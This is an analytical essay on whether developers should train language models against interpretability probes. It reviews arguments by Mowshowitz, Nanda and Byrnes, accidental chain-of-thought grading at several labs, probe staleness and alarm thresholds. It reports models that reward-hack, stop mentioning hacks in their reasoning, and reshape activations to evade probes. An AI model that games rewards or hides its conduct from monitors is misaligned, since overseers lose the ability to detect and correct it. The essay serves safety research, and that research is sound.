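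## The proposal to keep probes out of training, and how separation fails

The hidden tests in Zhou and Tao's experiment exposed the hacks because nothing in training depended on the tests. Many safety researchers propose keeping probes out of training in the same way. Developers would never train a model on a probe's score and would look at the score only to test the finished model.

### The argument for a held-out test

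The best-known version of the rule comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2025 essay in which Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Under his rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process behind it or on the tool that analyses this process, because they need the tool to detect misbehaviour. Byrnes also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts, but also partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

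A hypothetical example shows what a developer could lose by training against a probe. Suppose 20 of 100 trained models are deceptive, and a probe flags 18 of them along with 8 of the 80 honest models. Of the 74 models that pass, two (2.7%) are deceptive. Now suppose the developer trains all 100 models against the probe until every one passes, and ten of the deceptive models become honest while the other ten learn to evade the probe. This halves the number of deceptive models, but 10% of the models that pass are now deceptive, and the probe can no longer help find them.

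Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the reward-hacking study with Wong and Engels, replied in February 2026 that all training has this problem. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) points out that every training method optimises some proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers train on behaviour, avoid training on written reasoning and ignore the internals, but Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid training on internals.

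A commenter on Nanda's post gave the strongest argument for keeping probes out of training. If developers train against bad behaviour, they can check the result by reading the model's reasoning, and if they no longer trust the reasoning, they can examine the internals. But if they train against the internals and the warning signs disappear, they have no further way to check the result, and the model may have learned to represent its bad behaviour in a way they can't read.

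Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools. A nonlinear probe may work where a linear one fails, and a probe for one concept may survive training against a probe for another. Experiments by Fel and colleagues support this, since refitted linear probes still worked after training had ruined the original ones. However, a refitted probe needs labelled examples. Researchers can label programming hacks by running hidden tests, and harmful answers by reading them. They can't do the same for a model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked, since its text looks like that of an honest model. They would have to train the new probe on staged examples and hope that it generalises. The objection is therefore strongest for hidden motives, which are what many people most want probes to detect.

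Nanda also doubts that the held-out test is worth much yet. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and considers probes against misuse the only clearly useful application so far. If that's right, training on internals risks little today, though it could still spoil a better tool built later.

### Nanda's case for research

Nanda argues for research into this kind of training, not that laboratories should start using it on their best models. Developers need to train models to behave well in situations where good behaviour is hard to specify from the outside, and using the models' internals may make some of it easier to specify. For example, a probe might indicate whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it recognised a test.

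In February Nanda listed several open questions, and experiments have since partly answered two of them. One was whether a new probe would still work after a model had been trained against a fixed probe. It did in the language models that Fel and colleagues tested. The other was how much harder it is to break a probe without a gradient through it. Fel and colleagues found it much harder, although a plain penalty was enough to cause representation evasion in the programming task that Nanda studied with Wong and Engels. Nanda also asked about activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, but results for probes do not settle that question.

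Nanda worries most about methods that refit the probe regularly during training. A model can evade a fixed probe just by moving the information somewhere the probe doesn't read, but repeated refitting may lead training to favour representations that no probe can read easily.

One commenter disputed this. Training against a probe can improve the behaviour, shift the representations in a way that a refitted probe can still detect, or shift them in a way that no such probe can. If the representations have shifted once and a refitted probe still works, the commenter argued, the next round has roughly the same odds as the first, so anyone willing to accept the first should accept the next. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

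Even if the commenter is right about each round, the risk adds up over many rounds. If every refit carries a 5% chance of pushing the concept out of reach, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 refits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That chance would be lower if the behaviour improved early, leaving the penalty nothing to act on.

In the small network that Fel and colleagues studied, frequently refitting the probes produced a code that linear probes could barely read, but language-model experiments with refitted probes have so far shown little sign of such a code.

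The results so far point against another commenter's prediction that reinforcement learning would do more damage than a gradient through the probe. The commenter reasoned that a gradient would defeat only the probe it passes through, while a model that learned from rewards would find evasions that also worked on other probes. But the gradient damaged original probes at most layers, while the drift under Wong and colleagues' plain penalty stayed mostly at one layer.

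Nanda saw little immediate danger in any of this, partly because laboratories would find it hard to fit such methods into their highly optimised training software. A commenter disputed the difficulty, estimating that the work would take a few days at most. Inconvenience is weak protection against the simplest method, a plain reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only fairly annoying to add, because the software could run the finished text through the model again and apply the probe to the activations.

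The same discussion raised reward models as a precedent for using probes in training. Laboratories have long trained language models with these networks, which end in a linear layer that produces a single score. That layer is mathematically a linear probe, and its use doesn't seem to have harmed interpretability. The precedent offers limited reassurance, because a reward model is normally a separate network that reads the text, which makes it more like a probe on a frozen copy of the model than a probe on the live model.

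### Working with gradient descent

Goodfire's answer to the critics is to avoid "fighting backprop", a phrase Nanda quotes from the company. Backprop, or backpropagation, computes the gradients for training. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest way to a higher reward. The probe has to withstand everything training can do to it if breaking it is the only way to get a high reward. But if good behaviour is rewarded about as much, the probe only has to be harder to break than good behaviour is to learn.

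The two reward-hacking experiments fit this principle. Penalties ended the cheating in Countdown, where solving the problems honestly was easy, but often failed on the harder LeetCode problems. Nanda cites some support from CAFT, an earlier study that blocked unwanted concepts during fine-tuning so that models would generalise better.

But the principle applies to the model's behaviour, not to whether the probe still works. With a gradient through the probe, the Countdown models stopped cheating, but the original probe's performance still fell almost to chance. Good behaviour and a change in the activations were both easy to learn, and nothing in training limited the models to one of them. False alarms cause a related problem, as in the penalised LeetCode run without any hacking. A model can't avoid them by behaving better, so the penalty favours changing how it represents honest work.

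A developer who follows Goodfire's principle therefore also needs a probe with few false alarms, and a separate measurement of drift.

### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks straightforward training on the models' internals is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability some day becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought. His defence of training on internals concerns a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain.

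Byrnes's example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. Some part of the brain must therefore turn a belief into a reward signal, much as a probe turns an activation into a score. Yet people don't generally learn to believe their friends are fine just to avoid the bad feeling.

Byrnes explains this by proposing that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions fail. In a simplified model, desires are a learned linear function that assigns a value to each thought or plan, and reward changes that function. Byrnes argues that the reward signal then puts no direct pressure on the beliefs it was computed from.

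On February 13, 2026, Byrnes corrected this claim. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that does not. Learning beliefs would neither create the second plan nor push the system towards it. But if the system happens to carry out that plan and escapes the penalty, reward makes the plan more common. A plan that only partly avoids triggering the probe can also earn slightly more reward than usual, and training may then gradually improve it.

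Byrnes's corrected version blocks the direct route to representation evasion but leaves semantic evasion possible. The frozen copy is a rough counterpart for language models, since the reward can't change its activations. The results match the correction fairly well. In the harmlessness runs with a frozen copy, the original probe kept nearly all of its accuracy on the live model, and long training produced useless text that scored well.

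The counterpart is imperfect, because the live model still uses the same weights for what it represents and what it does. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts some updates to chosen parts of a network, so that a probe's rewards would change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable.

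### Accidental training on written reasoning

All the arguments for a held-out test assume that developers can keep the test out of training if they decide to. Laboratories have the most experience doing this with written reasoning, also called the chain of thought (CoT), and several have failed.

Google disclosed one case in October 2026, when it presented the safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The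 share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The main change was in whether the model wrote about its hacks, and it did not hack less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

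This accident concerned text, and the penalty didn't involve a probe. The figures don't show whether the model's activations still revealed the hacks. A probe might have detected hacks that the model had stopped mentioning, which is one of the better reasons for keeping a probe out of the reward.

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a smaller error in Opus 4.6's training, and had exposed Opus 4's reasoning because of unclear priorities. A commenter doubted that the 8% mattered, since the episodes involved office work, computer use and some science tasks, where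 the reward might depend only on the result. Another replied that a grading model that reads a plan to cheat would probably mark it down, even if its instructions mention only the task.

OpenAI also accidentally broke its own policy against grading reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models among those affected. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which had much less exposure than the previous version, also showed no significant difference. So accidental exposure doesn't always cause visible harm. Google's run may have been worse because its penalty targeted shortcuts, which were what the model was discussing.

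The Anthropic post suggests two checks that take little effort. The first is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. The earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so this check would have found it at most 1% of the time. The second is to change only the reasoning in a finished episode and see whether the reward changes. OpenAI found its errors with an automated system. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this system to scan earlier training runs.

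Developers could adapt the second check to a probe by replacing the probe's scores with random numbers and seeing whether any reward, prompt or selection of training examples changes.

### Effects of training on outputs alone

Drori and colleagues argue in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) that hiding the reasoning from the grader may not stop training from obfuscating it. This can happen because of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. GRPO, for example, gives a whole rollout one advantage, which applies to the reasoning tokens as well as the answer tokens.

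Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, and a judge that sees only the final answer subtracts 1 if it notices the hack. When the model's reasoning discusses the hack openly, its answer tends to give the hack away, and the judge notices 80% of the time, so the average reward is 0.2. When the reasoning doesn't mention the hack, the judge notices 40% of the time, and the average reward is 0.6. Training therefore makes reasoning that doesn't mention the hack more common, even though the judge never sees the reasoning.

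Habits can also spread between the reasoning and the answer because the same weights produce both. A model that learns to leave suspicious remarks out of its answers may leave them out of its reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this spread matters more than the accidents. In an appendix to the post on Anthropic's errors, Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer, so training on one carries over to the other. The guess is informed, but most of the training of these models is secret.

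Both routes could in principle affect activations. If certain internal states tend to produce answers that satisfy a judge, training will strengthen the computations that produce those states, whether or not a probe reads them. One could test this directly by training one model with an ordinary task reward and another with an added judge of the final answer, then comparing a probe's scores for the two models on the same texts.

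The closest evidence comes from Fel and colleagues, whose rewards were computed from a frozen copy of the model and never from the live model's activations. Accuracy fell only slightly in the harmlessness runs, so any effect there can only be small. It fell further in Countdown, but the task itself could have caused that drop. These results do not establish that what Drori and colleagues argued about written reasoning also holds for activations.

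### Probes that go out of date

A probe can also fail when nobody has trained the model against it, directly or indirectly. Developers often update a model after fitting a probe to it, and the old probe may no longer work on the new activations, a problem researchers call staleness.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on several open models before and after routine changes. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, mostly left the probes intact. Fine-tuning often made them stale. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether a model would refuse or comply were more stable, even when the fine-tuning changed that behaviour. How much an update changes a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether the probe for it still works.

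A small update to a model can make probes less accurate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which standard probes lost 8.1 points after a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to refuse harmful requests from only 256 examples.

The paper's remedy is to describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. In two dimensions, take a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, a harmful text at (3, 1) and an anchor at (1, 0). The probe scores the text at σ(2) = 0.88. Suppose an update rotates all the activations by 90 degrees, which moves the text to (−1, 3) and the anchor to (0, 1). The old probe now scores the text at σ(−2) = 0.12, but the dot product of text and anchor is still 3. A probe that reads such similarities would give the same score after the rotation.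 Real updates do more than rotate activations, and the results depended on how the researchers chose the anchors. A version with global anchors substantially reduced staleness, while a local version helped on a 3-billion-parameter model but made matters worse on the larger one.

Staleness and adaptation have different causes. Ordinary updates contain no signal from the probe, so they don't particularly tend to lower the scores of bad texts. They may raise those scores, or cause false alarms by raising the scores of harmless texts. Training against a probe favours low scores. A developer can separate the two effects by repeating a training run without the probe in the reward. If the average score on a set of stored hacks falls by 0.10 in that run and by 0.24 in the original, the probe's influence accounts for roughly 0.14.

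A developer who never trains on a probe still can't assume that it works on the finished model, because fine-tuning can make the probe stale. Duan recommends revalidating monitors after every round of fine-tuning, using a method that predicts which ones to check first. The usual repair Duan recommends is a realignment step that needs no new labels.

A new validation must also cover the alarm threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to monitor an AI agent that had just read a tool's output containing a planted malicious instruction. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey the instruction. The model had not changed, so the failure came from applying a threshold chosen on one set of tasks to another.

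Gao also calculates how many harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If the false positive rate above some score is α, all m cases stay below that score with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance of error under δ,

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With a 5% chance of error, m is 59 for a false positive rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Neither value guarantees how many bad cases the probe will catch.

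### What laboratories say about their own monitors

Google has published the broadest rule. In its Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company says it avoids "training directly against our monitors" and avoids using their outputs as a training signal. Read literally, this would rule out both penalties and filters.

It is less clear that the rule covers probes. The passage follows a description of monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions, and Google says the rule is meant to preserve its ability to monitor the chain of thought. Elsewhere, the report lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that run while people use the model, but it does not repeat the rule there. OpenAI's policy is narrower, covering only the grading of written reasoning. A laboratory could reward a model for a low probe score without violating OpenAI's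 policy, or Google's if read narrowly.

Google uses its monitors' findings to harden its training environments. If a monitor detects a model exploiting a loophole, engineers can close the loophole without penalizing the model for being caught. This is much safer than using the monitor to shape the reward, but the monitor still influences training, because engineers fix the loopholes it detects and the model can keep earning rewards from the ones it misses.

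Decisions about whole models can have a similar effect. Suppose a training recipe produces only deceptive models, and a held-out probe misses one in ten of them. A developer who discards each model that fails and reruns the recipe has a 65% chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. A model that passes has been selected for evading the probe, even though no reward or training set contained a probe score. A record of failed attempts would at least show how many similar models the probe had flagged before one passed.
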